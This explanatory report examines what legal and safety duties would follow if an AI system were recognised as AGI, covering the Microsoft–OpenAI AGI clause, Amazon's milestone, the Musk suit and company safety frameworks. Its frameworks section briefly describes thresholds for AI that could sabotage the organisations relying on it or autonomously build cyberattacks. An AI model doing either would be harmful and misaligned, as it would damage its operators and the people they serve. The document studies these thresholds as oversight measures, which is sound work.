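# What legal and safety duties would follow if an AI system were recognised as AGI

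## What counts as recognising AGI, and has anyone done it?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work. Several AI companies say they aim to build it, but there is no agreed test for whether a system qualifies. For years this mattered mainly to researchers. It became a legal matter when companies put the term into contracts and legislators began drafting bills around it, because a contract or law can make a duty depend on whether a system is AGI. Recognition here means a statement by a company, contract panel, court, legislature or regulator that a given system is AGI.

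The term AGI began as a name for an ambition. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), a Chinese essay on why people still won't call GPT-6 AGI, traces the term to the physicist Mark Gubrud, who used it in a 1997 paper on military automation and the risks of technology. Hardly anyone noticed, and a group of AI researchers arrived at the same phrase in 2001 and 2002 while looking for a book title. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind, proposed it, partly because the abbreviation was easy to say. The group wanted to distinguish machines with broad abilities from chess programs and spam filters, which requires much less precision than a legal standard for a judge to apply.

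### The definition in OpenAI's charter

The best-known definition of AGI is in OpenAI's 2018 charter, a short statement of the company's principles: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition is hard to apply to a particular model, even though it looks fairly concrete.

- "Highly autonomous" comes with no measure. Huxiu's essay puts the length of task that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's model of September 2026, can handle alone at 12 hours if a 50% success rate is good enough, and at 70 minutes if the rate has to be 80%. Either figure could be the relevant one.
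- "Outperform humans" leaves open which humans: the average worker, a trained specialist or the best person in the field.
- "Most" needs a unit. Suppose a system beats people in 60% of occupations, but those occupations pay only 40% of all wages. It passes on one count and fails on the other.
- "Economically valuable" moves with the economy. Rebecca Johnson, an AI evaluation specialist at the University of Sydney, points out in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) that the value of work depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward. One awkward result is that a system which makes a kind of work very cheap may also shrink that work's share of the total.

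The wording also changes as people repeat it. In the Fortune article *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, Forlini (2026) gave the definition as a system that does all, rather than most, economically valuable work at least as well as humans. A system could easily meet the "most" standard and still fall well short of "all".

OpenAI's charter names no test for AGI and gives nobody the job of deciding. The company has a benchmark for economically valuable work, GDPval, but left it out of the launch materials for Astra, an omission that TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* describes as odd in the circumstances. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses a second definition, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which doesn't mention work or autonomy. Johnson objects that nobody can measure this without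 first settling which humans, at what tasks and with which tools. Other definitions start from how efficiently a system learns or how far it speeds up research, so the same model can meet one definition and fail another.

### Five kinds of recognition

With no test to appeal to, the legal weight of a recognition depends on who makes it and who has to live with it.

The easiest form of recognition is a company's statement that it has reached AGI. On its own, the statement binds nobody outside the company. It can bind the company itself if the company has promised to do something on reaching AGI, and a false claim about a product can cause separate legal trouble. A board resolution or a filing with a securities regulator commits a company more firmly than an executive's remark to reporters.

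A finding under a contract has more force, but it binds only the parties. They can agree that a right begins or ends when AGI arrives, and let a board, an arbitrator or a panel of experts decide whether it has. The agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft once had an AGI clause but no longer does.

A court would rule on whether a system was AGI only if a contract or statute in the case depended on the answer. A factual finding that one company's model was AGI would bind the parties, but it would not require anyone else to treat the model that way. Lower courts might have to follow the court's interpretation of the term.

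Legislators can bind everyone within a law's reach by putting a definition in the statute, but they normally describe a class of systems without naming any. Developers then have to judge whether their own models fit, and regulators or courts check that judgement later. If a legislature copied the charter's wording, developers, regulators and courts would have to settle all the questions it leaves open.

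The last kind is designation, a regulator's formal decision that a particular model or company falls under a set of duties. It binds the company, which can usually challenge it. A recent American example does not involve the term AGI. The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) reports that, under an executive order of June 2026, the director of the National Security Agency uses a classified benchmarking process to decide which models are "covered frontier models". The force of a designation depends on the duties attached to it, and developers take part in this scheme voluntarily, so the maker of a designated model may decline to join.

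### What happened on 3 September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, at first to a limited set of business customers. Its main advertised feature was computer use, which means the model operates ordinary software much as a person would. OpenAI trained it on more than 100,000 graphics processors in Texas, in the company's largest training run.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and co-founder, briefed reporters that day and closed with the words "Welcome to the AGI era." Forlini reports that he called it "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era" and said it would be reasonable to call Astra the first AGI. The Next Web reports that he left it "up to the reader to decide", then added, "I think we're there." Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, also reports that Brockman presented this as his personal belief and left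 the verdict to users.

One reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI, which is the question that matters for legal purposes. Brockman replied that the term was no longer tied to a contractual trigger, and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes the account of this exchange by Frederic Lardinois of The New Stack, a software news site. Huxiu's essay reports it in nearly the same terms.

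Asked about formal status, Brockman said it had stopped mattering, which is strictly neither a yes nor a no. While the Microsoft clause was in force, declaring AGI could have moved rights between OpenAI and Microsoft, so an executive had good reason to be careful with the word. Siegler thinks AGI has become a marketing term and that OpenAI now loses nothing by using it. That seems right as far as the contract goes, but how customers, investors or a consumer regulator might respond to the claim is a separate question.

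Brockman had been just as vague in a longer conversation recorded before the launch, Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. He called AGI "this blurry thing" and recalled that people at OpenAI had once expected a single moment that everyone would recognise, but that it had not gone that way.

Several news reports attributed Brockman's personal view to OpenAI. Horne (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*, kept the two separate, reporting that OpenAI was not officially calling the model AGI but that its president personally thought AGI had arrived. The headline of International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026) credits the "AGI era" claim to the company, while the article's first sentence credits it to Brockman. Fried's piece has the same mismatch between headline and text. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI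 era'*, wrote that the company says Astra "likely marks the onset" of AGI, and followed this with Brockman's closing line. Fast Company Middle East's *OpenAI unleashes Astra, its most capable and controversial model yet* also dropped the "likely" and reported that OpenAI "says GPT-6 Astra marks the arrival of AGI".

Brockman's words as reported don't show that OpenAI formally recognised AGI on 3 September, though the headlines suggest it did. The opening of the launch post, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, doesn't show this either. It introduces the model as the most intelligent and best aligned in the world and lists its test scores.

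OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had meanwhile called AGI "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term", Information Age reports, on the first episode of a podcast from the technology newsletter Sources, due out on 1 September. Altman has not been consistent about the term, so a lawyer would struggle to establish OpenAI's official position from his statements. At a preview of Astra for selected customers, according to Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026), Altman expected the model to invent things that matter and called that "a very AGI-like thing". On another podcast, quoted by Windows Central, he suggested that AGI had gone "whooshing by", conceded "okay, fine, we built AGIs", and admitted that OpenAI had never defined the term. OpenAI's charter does define it, so Altman presumably meant that OpenAI had no definition anybody could use.

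Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, made the plainest statement a few days later, when he wrote on social media that "AGI has arrived" with Astra. Nvidia is a major partner of OpenAI but did not build the model. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), from the AGI Society, a research association, notes that neither Huang nor Brockman gave a definition, a test or a standard of evidence.

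Independent specialists were unconvinced. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told Information Age that people would surely find trivial things an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Johnson thought the public evidence could not settle the matter because there was no stable definition to judge it against. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a reasoning benchmark that Brockman had cited, called Astra meaningful progress but added, "we are not claiming that it is AGI". In the foundation's own results, Astra's score depended heavily on the set-up, rising from 62.7% with the foundation's standard software to 99.9% with an adapter that kept the model's working notes between steps.

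The heads of two companies have said, with different degrees of caution, that AGI is here. Such statements are the weakest kind of recognition, and it is doubtful whether Brockman's counts as a statement by the company at all. The launch did not lead to any contractual finding, court ruling or regulator's decision that Astra is AGI.

### Triggers and training compute

A trigger is a fact that brings a duty or right into effect under a rule or contract. In many countries, for example, a business must register for sales tax once its turnover passes a set figure, whatever the owner calls the business. AGI could also be a trigger, as it was in the Microsoft agreement, but the people who write rules for AI have mostly preferred other facts: how large a model is, what it can do, and how much money its developer makes. OpenAI's rating of Astra as "critical" for cybersecurity is a trigger based on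 what the model can do. Unlike Brockman's welcome, it changed who could use which version of the model.

The usual measure of size is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A rule that applies above a set amount has a compute threshold. The EU's AI Act uses 10^25 operations for its heaviest duties on models, and several US state laws use 10^26. The attraction for legislators is that a developer can work out the figure in advance, before anybody has argued about how clever the model is. A good approximation needs only two numbers:

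operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, which training sets. Tokens are the pieces of text, roughly words or parts of words, that the model learns from. The 6 is the approximate number of operations that training takes per parameter for each token. About two of these, a multiplication and an addition, are used to make a prediction, and about four are used to work backwards through the model to find out how each parameter should change. Many large models use only some of their parameters on any given token, and for those models only the active parameters count. The formula leaves out some of the work, such as relating distant parts of a long text to each other, so a developer close to a threshold would need a proper count. It is accurate enough for a model several times above or below the threshold.

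### Three test cases

Astra is very large, very capable, made by a rich company and loosely called AGI, so a duty that falls on OpenAI could come from any of those facts. Three hypothetical models help to separate these facts, which real launches combine.

| | Case A | Case B | Case C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 10^12 | 10^12 | 5 × 10^10 |
| Training tokens | 8 × 10^13 | 8 × 10^13 | 1.5 × 10^13 |
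| Training compute (operations) | 4.8 × 10^26 | 4.8 × 10^26 | 4.5 × 10^24 |
| Developer's annual revenue | Above $500 million | Above $500 million | Far below $500 million |
| Called AGI? | Yes, formally, by its developer | No | Yes, by its developer, and outside testers agree |

For Case A, training comes to 6 × 10^12 × 8 × 10^13 = 4.8 × 10^26 operations, which is 48 times the European threshold and nearly five times the American one. For Case C, it comes to 6 × 5 × 10^10 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 4.5 × 10^24 operations, which is less than half the European threshold and under a twentieth of the American one. The Case A model took about 107 times as much computing to train as the Case C model.

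As of September 2026, Astra is closer to Case B, a large model from a rich company that has made no formal declaration. Brockman, OpenAI's president, has given an opinion but avoided the formal declaration that the company makes in Case A. Case A is not a description of Astra, whose size OpenAI has not published.

Cases A and B involve the same model, with the same abilities and the same developer, and differ only in the declaration. If a law or contract puts a duty on the developer in Case A but not in Case B, the declaration caused that duty. Duties that apply in both cases don't depend on the declaration, however heavy they are.

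Case C tests thresholds based on size. The evidence of AGI is stronger than in Case A because outside testers support the developer's claim, but the model and the company are both small. A rule based only on compute or only on revenue will not cover it. A law that combines the two needs closer reading to determine which one exempts the developer, since Case C falls below both. A capability threshold, which depends on what a model can do, might still apply.

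## What did companies' contracts and charters attach to AGI?

The best-known contract with terms triggered by AGI is between OpenAI and Microsoft, an early investor in OpenAI that became its main supplier of computing. They rewrote the AGI terms several times between 2019 and 2026. OpenAI also promised in its charter to help a rival that got close to AGI first, and Amazon may have agreed to pay OpenAI a large sum if OpenAI reached AGI.

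### What Microsoft stood to lose

When Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI needed money for computing power but did not want to become a product company, so it offered to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as the preferred partner for selling them. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, collected the later versions of this arrangement and describes it as cancelling Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI arrived. The phrase "pre-AGI" could also mean, more narrowly, that Microsoft kept its licence to older models but got no rights to the AGI system itself. That would still have harmed Microsoft's business, because its Copilot assistant was built on OpenAI's models and would have been left with outdated ones.

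The 36-page contract from 2019 became public in 2026 as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), it used the charter's definition of AGI, changed from plural to singular. The contract therefore had all the charter's problems, and the parties dealt with them by letting one side decide. *Expert panel will determine AGI arrival in new Microsoft-OpenAI agreement* reports that under the old arrangement, OpenAI alone would determine when it had reached AGI. In practice, that meant Microsoft could lose rights it had paid for if OpenAI's board voted that AGI had been reached.

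Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified at the Musk trial that the company had been "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI" for its core technology. GeekWire reports that he wanted to be sure Microsoft had access to the intellectual property from the partnership and kept building its own knowledge.

A 2023 agreement added a financial test. Willison quotes a report by The Information, a technology news site, that OpenAI would reach AGI only when it had systems with "the ability to generate the maximum total profits" due to its earliest investors, including Microsoft. Those profits would total about $100 billion. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* presents this test as an addition to the definition based on economically valuable work, so a system would have had to pass both.

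The $100 billion threshold makes more sense as a commercial term than as a measure of intelligence. OpenAI had capped what early investors could earn, and under this test Microsoft would lose its rights only once OpenAI could pay those investors the full capped amount.

The $100 billion figure was also less exact than it looks. A system can have the ability to generate that sum before earning any of it, so somebody would have had to accept a forecast. The Decoder's summary omits the word "ability", so under its wording the systems would have to generate the returns. That standard would have put AGI many years off, since OpenAI was losing money and did not expect an annual profit before 2029. A source also told The Information that Microsoft would get access to whatever OpenAI developed by 2030 regardless. If so, Microsoft had less to fear from the clause than many people assumed.

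### The expert panel of October 2025

Microsoft and OpenAI signed a new agreement in October 2025, when OpenAI was turning its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Microsoft held roughly 27% of the new company afterwards, worth about $135 billion. Under the terms OpenAI (2025) summarised in *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership*, OpenAI would still declare AGI, but an "independent expert panel" would have to verify the declaration.

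The table shows these terms alongside those that replaced them six months later. Azure is Microsoft's cloud computing service, and an API lets other companies' software use a model.

| Subject | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of OpenAI's revenue paid to Microsoft | Until the panel verified AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032, including models built after AGI | Through 2032 |
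| Exclusivity of that licence | Until AGI | None |
| Azure's exclusive right to host OpenAI's API | Until AGI | None; OpenAI may use any cloud |
| Microsoft's access to research methods | Until the panel verified AGI, or through 2030 if that came first | No published term |
| Compute limits on Microsoft's own AGI work using OpenAI's IP | Until OpenAI declared AGI | No published term |

Microsoft was now much better protected than under the original clause. It would no longer lose the models if OpenAI reached AGI, since its licence ran through 2032 and covered models made after AGI, subject to "appropriate safety guardrails" that the companies did not describe. It would lose exclusivity, its share of revenue and its access to OpenAI's research. Losing research access could have been serious, because OpenAI counted models meant only for research or internal deployment (use by its own staff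 and systems) as research. A company that had built AGI might well keep its best model in-house for a while, and a verified declaration would have allowed OpenAI to deny Microsoft access to that model.

The new agreement left Microsoft free to pursue AGI alone or with other companies, but if it used OpenAI's IP to do so before OpenAI declared AGI, its models had to stay under certain compute thresholds. The companies gave no figures but said the thresholds were "significantly larger" than the systems then used to train leading models. Presumably OpenAI did not want its own inventions to help Microsoft reach AGI first. Under the published wording, a declaration was enough to lift these limits, but the revenue share ended only when the panel verified AGI. In the summary, exclusivity lasts "until" AGI, so it is unclear whether a declaration would have been enough to end it.

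OpenAI had good reason to want the panel to confirm AGI early, because it could then stop sharing revenue with Microsoft and sell its models through other clouds. Microsoft had reason to want a later confirmation, but it also owned 27% of OpenAI. For every dollar that OpenAI no longer had to share, Microsoft would lose a dollar of income and gain an indirect claim on about 27 cents as a shareholder. Microsoft was also becoming less dependent on OpenAI. *OpenAI has an AGI problem* notes that it had begun buying AI from Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals, the month before the deal.

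### What the panel would have needed

A lot of money depends on the expert panel's decision, but The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* reports that the companies did not disclose who would sit on the panel, what criteria it would use or what they meant by AGI. On a joint podcast, Altman and Nadella showed no sign of agreeing on a definition.

To reach a decision that both companies would accept, the panel would have needed at least the following:

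- **A definition it could apply.** Its members would have had to know whether the $100 billion test still counted. If it did, they needed accountants as well as computer scientists.
- **Members whom both sides trusted.** Many of the people best qualified to judge a leading model work for an AI company, own shares in one or have advised one. Commercial arbitration often gets round this by having each side choose one member and those two choose a chair.
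- **Access to the system.** The panel would have had to test the model itself, perhaps before release, with enough computing time to try long tasks. Test scores chosen by OpenAI would not have been enough.
- **A deadline.** The revenue share continued until verification, so every month of deliberation was worth money to Microsoft.
- **Rules for a refusal.** If the panel said no, could OpenAI declare AGI again the next week with a slightly better model? Could either company challenge the result in court?

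The companies may have settled some of this in their contract, which they have not published. Their leaders had little enthusiasm for the concept of AGI. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless*, Altman called AGI "not a super useful term" in August 2025, a couple of months before the companies tied so much to it. He and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, preferred to aim for a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028, and planned to define that when the time came.

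Neither company has announced any appointments to the panel. They could have chosen members privately, but there is no public evidence that they did. OpenAI also made no formal declaration for a panel to verify while the terms were in force.

### How the clause ended

On 27 February 2026, when OpenAI announced new investors including Amazon, it also published a joint statement with Microsoft to reassure people about the companies' existing partnership. The companies confirmed that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining whether AGI has been achieved were unchanged, but they did not repeat the definition (OpenAI, 2026).

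Two months later the companies amended the agreement again. OpenAI (2026) announced in *The next phase of the Microsoft OpenAI partnership* that it would keep paying Microsoft the same percentage of its revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" and subject to a total cap. Microsoft would stop paying OpenAI a share of its own revenue. The announcement does not mention AGI or the panel.

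Willison took the phrase about technology progress to mean that the clause no longer applied. Foley (2026) read it the same way in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*, an analysis for a firm that advises Microsoft's customers. That reading is hard to dispute for the payments, and there is no exclusivity left for AGI to end. The evidence on research methods is thinner, because the announcement covers only models and products, and an old term it didn't mention could have survived in the contract. Brockman's remark in September that AGI was no longer tied to a contractual trigger suggests that no such term survived.

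OpenAI gave up a clause that could have freed it from its payments, and Altman had offered part of an explanation in February. In an interview transcribed by CNBC (2026), he said that OpenAI now thought of AGI as "a near term thing" and was not making new deals that would stop when it arrived. A partner has little reason to sign a long contract that may end in a year or two. OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and Associated Press' *Microsoft cuts OpenAI revenue share* (2026) quotes the analyst Dan Ives as saying that the new terms put it on a strong path towards that. The cap gave OpenAI another way to end the payments. PitchBook's *An Eye on OpenAI* (2026), a note for investors, puts the cap at $38 billion and forecasts that OpenAI will reach it around 2028. If that is right, the payments will stop early because they have reached a fixed total, which is much easier to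 verify than AGI.

Microsoft gave up exclusive rights that OpenAI was already weakening through its deals with Amazon and Google. In return, it got payments that would continue even if AGI were declared. Wes Miller, one of Foley's colleagues, thought the change might also distract regulators who worried about Microsoft locking customers in.

### Amazon's undisclosed milestone

Amazon's investment in OpenAI may instead have used AGI to trigger a payment. Shortly before the deal, Muppidi, Gardizy and Holmes reported in *Amazon's $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI Could Hinge on IPO, AGI* that part of the money could depend on OpenAI either reaching AGI or going public. Reuters' *Amazon's $50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI* (2026) relayed the figures as $15 billion upfront and another $35 billion if either event happened. The companies were still negotiating at the time.

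When Amazon announced the deal, it said the $35 billion would follow "when certain conditions are met". GeekWire's *How Amazon's $50B OpenAI deal actually works* gives more detail from filings with the US securities regulator. Amazon may buy its remaining shares at any time, but a public offering of OpenAI's shares or a "Mandatory Funding Event" can force it to. Amazon has five business days to pay after a Mandatory Funding Event, but the definition of that event is blacked out in the public version of the filing. Amazon's obligation expires at the end of 2028, or earlier if the companies' separate collaboration agreement ends.

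Altman's comment about new deals referred to deals that stop at AGI, as Microsoft's did, so it doesn't rule out a payment that begins at AGI. GeekWire nevertheless took it as a signal that the hidden milestone was something other than AGI. An AGI condition was reported during the negotiations, but the published documents neither confirm it nor rule it out.

A stock market listing may make it unnecessary to decide whether OpenAI has built AGI. PitchBook's note describes plans for OpenAI to list its shares in the last quarter of 2026. Once OpenAI had filed confidentially for a listing and notified Amazon, Amazon would have to buy all the remaining shares within four weeks of the notice or five business days after the public filing, whichever was later.

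### Musk's attempt to have a court decide

Musk tried to use the original Microsoft clause against OpenAI, which he had co-founded. In February 2024 he asked a California state court to declare that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, was AGI. Microsoft's licence covered only technology short of AGI, so the declaration would have put GPT-4 outside it. The claim would have been hard to win because GPT-4 mostly answered one request at a time, which is far from "highly autonomous", and Musk was not a party to the contract he was relying on. He withdrew the case that June, before any ruling on the question, and sued again in federal court in August.

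The federal case was mainly about whether OpenAI had betrayed its non-profit origins. In its answer and counterclaims, OpenAI (2025) described AGI as artificial intelligence "with the ability to outperform humans". This is looser than the charter's wording because it leaves out autonomy and economically valuable work, but it comes from an introductory statement and OpenAI was not proposing a test.

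The trial opened in Oakland in April 2026 and ended on 18 May. After three weeks of testimony, the nine jurors took two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that the time limit was three years and that the jury did not rule on the merits. The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026) reports that the verdict form contained only questions about the time limit. Musk announced an appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Winning it would not revive his request about GPT-4, which was part of the case he withdrew. The Microsoft clause that gave the request a purpose is also gone.

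### The promise to stop competing

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI committed to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before it did. The company was worried that late-stage AGI development could become a race that left too little time for safety. It would work out the details case by case, but it suggested that the commitment would typically take effect once the rival was more likely than not to succeed within two years.

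This promise would take effect before AGI exists, so it depends on a forecast. Someone has to estimate a rival's chances, probably without seeing its unreleased models, and judge whether the rival is careful enough to deserve help. The charter doesn't say who, so in practice OpenAI decides. A company that expects to win can always avoid helping by concluding that its rival isn't close to AGI, safe enough, or ahead.

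OpenAI nevertheless presented the promise as a real safeguard. Its *Planning for AGI and beyond* describes the promise and the cap on investors' returns as parts of a structure meant to align the company's incentives with a good outcome.

It is doubtful whether anyone could enforce the promise in OpenAI's charter. A rival would have trouble suing, since it gave nothing in exchange for the promise and the charter leaves the specifics to later agreements. If OpenAI signed such an agreement, the rival could rely on that instead. The charter describes the company's main duty as one to humanity, which cannot sue. Donors could also face difficulty. Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* reports that OpenAI's lawyer argued at trial that no evidence showed Musk had attached any restrictions to his donations. The jury did not decide that question. State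 attorneys general, who supervise charities, could perhaps act if OpenAI's non-profit parent abandoned its purpose, but they would have to show that this promise was part of that purpose.

*Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published in April 2026, lists five principles to guide OpenAI's work, and none of them commits the company to stop and help a rival. In the closest passage, OpenAI expects periods when it will need to collaborate with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. This is weaker than a commitment to stop and help a rival, because OpenAI can collaborate on a safety problem while competing everywhere else. It is also broader, because it does not depend on a rival being ahead.

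Euronews (2026) concluded that OpenAI would no longer step aside. Altman did not say that, or that the principles replaced the charter, which was still on the company's website in June. But that month OpenAI (2026) described its work as guided by the five principles. In November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman wrote that, commercially, "competition drives progress" and helps prevent a concentration of power. The promise to step aside is still in writing, but it would be unwise to rely on it. Altman committed in April to being open about when and why the company's principles change, and an easy way to do that would be to state plainly whether this promise still applies.

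### The three cases under these terms

None of the three hypothetical developers is OpenAI, so this comparison assumes that each had signed the terms OpenAI agreed with Microsoft in October 2025. In Case A, the developer of the large model declares it AGI. That declaration would have lifted the compute limits on Microsoft and sent the question to the panel. If the panel agreed, the revenue share, exclusivity and access to research would have ended. If the panel disagreed, the developer would have kept paying Microsoft a share of its revenue. In Case B, the model is the same but the developer makes no declaration, so the panel would have had nothing to verify and Microsoft would have kept all its rights.

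Case C, the small model that outside testers also consider AGI, would have had the best chance with a panel, provided the panel looked only at ability. The outside testers' opinion would have been useful evidence but not binding. The older profit test would have been much harder to meet. The developer's revenue is far below $500 million a year, and even if all of it were profit, reaching $100 billion would take more than 200 years, so the developer would have had to argue that the model was capable of earning that much.

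Under the April 2026 terms, the obligations are the same in all three cases. The developer shares revenue through 2030 or until the payments reach the cap, and Microsoft keeps its non-exclusive licence through 2032, whether or not anyone calls the model AGI. OpenAI's charter promise also applies equally to Cases A and B, because it depends on how close a rival is to AGI and how carefully that rival works. Under a contract like Amazon's, the declaration in Case A could still bring in $35 billion, but only if the redacted milestone is AGI and a declaration is enough to meet it.

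## What do AI companies' own safety rules require when a model becomes more capable?

A safety framework is a company's published rules on which capabilities it tests for and what safeguards each level of capability requires. AI companies adopted the first frameworks voluntarily in 2023. These later served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all have frameworks, and none uses AGI as a trigger. While Microsoft and OpenAI were tying payments to AGI, OpenAI's own rules for releasing models depended on what each model could do.

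### How a framework works

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) mentions AGI only in its opening line about the company's mission. The rest deals with capabilities that are useful for biological and chemical weapons, are useful for cyberattacks, or speed up AI research itself. OpenAI chose these because they could lead to severe harm, which it defines as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or doing economic damage that runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI addresses smaller harms in other policies.

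Each category has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it makes an existing danger significantly worse, for example by giving someone with basic technical training real help in making a known biological weapon. It reaches Critical if it creates an unprecedented danger, for example by enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new weapon.

OpenAI gets from a new model to a decision in four steps.

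1. **Testing.** Staff run automated tests on a version of the model that rarely refuses requests, using the best tools available, because they want to know what a determined attacker could get out of it. Each test has a score, fixed in advance, that suggests the model may have crossed a threshold.
2. **Rating.** An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, reads the results and decides whether the model has crossed the threshold. It can also ask for deeper work, such as trials by outside experts. The scores inform the rating but don't settle it.
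3. **Safeguards.** If the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a report on how it could cause severe harm, which safeguards would prevent that, how well they work and how much risk remains.
4. **Decision.** The group makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or a delegate decides. A committee of the board can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

The Safety Advisory Group has limited independence. OpenAI's leaders appoint its members and its chair, and they can make a decision without it.

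If a model is rated High, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it and proper security while developing it. A Critical rating also requires safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release the model. Until the company has worked out which safeguards would be adequate for a Critical model, the framework requires it to "halt further development".

For each of its thresholds, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets out both what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do and what it thinks every leading developer ought to do. The thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, AI systems with enough access and independence to sabotage the organisations that rely on them, and the automation of research. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December.

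Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework calls its thresholds "critical capability levels". The September 2025 version covers weapons, cyberattacks, AI research and harmful manipulation, and has no level for AGI.

### Thresholds for automating AI research

In these frameworks, the closest thing to an AGI threshold is the one for AI that can do AI research. That research involves programming, mathematics, planning and judgement about experiments, and a system that did it well could help build its own successor.

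| Company | Lower threshold | Upper threshold | What the upper threshold requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | As useful as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | A superhuman research agent, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | Halting development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
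| Anthropic | None | Models that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or a doubled rate of AI progress that plausibly comes from automation | Security research, logs of all critical development work, alignment tests and risk reports with outside review |
| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | AI has sped up AI progress substantially beyond historical rates | Can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at comparable cost | Tighter security, and a review of the safety case before release or large-scale internal use |

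None of these is a test for AGI. A system that was excellent at machine learning but poor at much other office work could cross the research threshold without matching people across most cognitive tasks. If the standard for AGI is the average worker, a system could also meet that standard without crossing the research threshold, since the average worker could not replace a research team at Anthropic.

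Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' progress in one. Anthropic gives the example of a year in which developers use three times as much computing for training and their algorithms become three times as efficient, which together give 3 × 3 = 9 times as much effective computing. At double the rate, a company would make a 9 × 9 = 81-fold gain in one year. Making researchers twice as productive might not be enough to double the rate of progress, because experiments also take computing and time.

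Anthropic has already announced that it met this threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes a filing of 10 November 2026 to the US securities regulator, in which Anthropic based the decision on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. The day before, in the safety document for its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic concluded with some uncertainty that this model does not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the policy counts a doubling that Anthropic expects as well as one it has observed.

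This is a formal recognition in a legal filing, so it is firmer than anything OpenAI's executives have said about AGI. It triggered the measures in Anthropic's plan, which do not include a pause. The threshold's definition doesn't mention AGI.

Anthropic may have been late to reach this conclusion. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had access to a private version of Anthropic's August risk report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed little catastrophic risk, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold by then, almost four months before the filing.

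Outsiders can check little of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports the headline finding that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. That is close to the doubling in the policy, but the policy's baseline is a period before AI contributed much to the research.

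OpenAI has reached only its lower threshold. In November 2026 it rated GPT-6.2 Astra High for self-improvement, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*. At that level, OpenAI's framework requires stronger security but no pause.

### Why OpenAI held back GPT-6 Astra

The first GPT-6 Astra, which prompted Brockman's "AGI era" remark, was the first model that OpenAI rated Critical in any category. The category was cybersecurity, and a model is Critical there if it meets either of two conditions:

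- It can find previously unknown flaws, of every level of severity, in many well-protected real-world systems and build working attacks on them without human help.
- It can plan and carry out new kinds of cyberattack on well-protected targets when someone gives it only a general goal.

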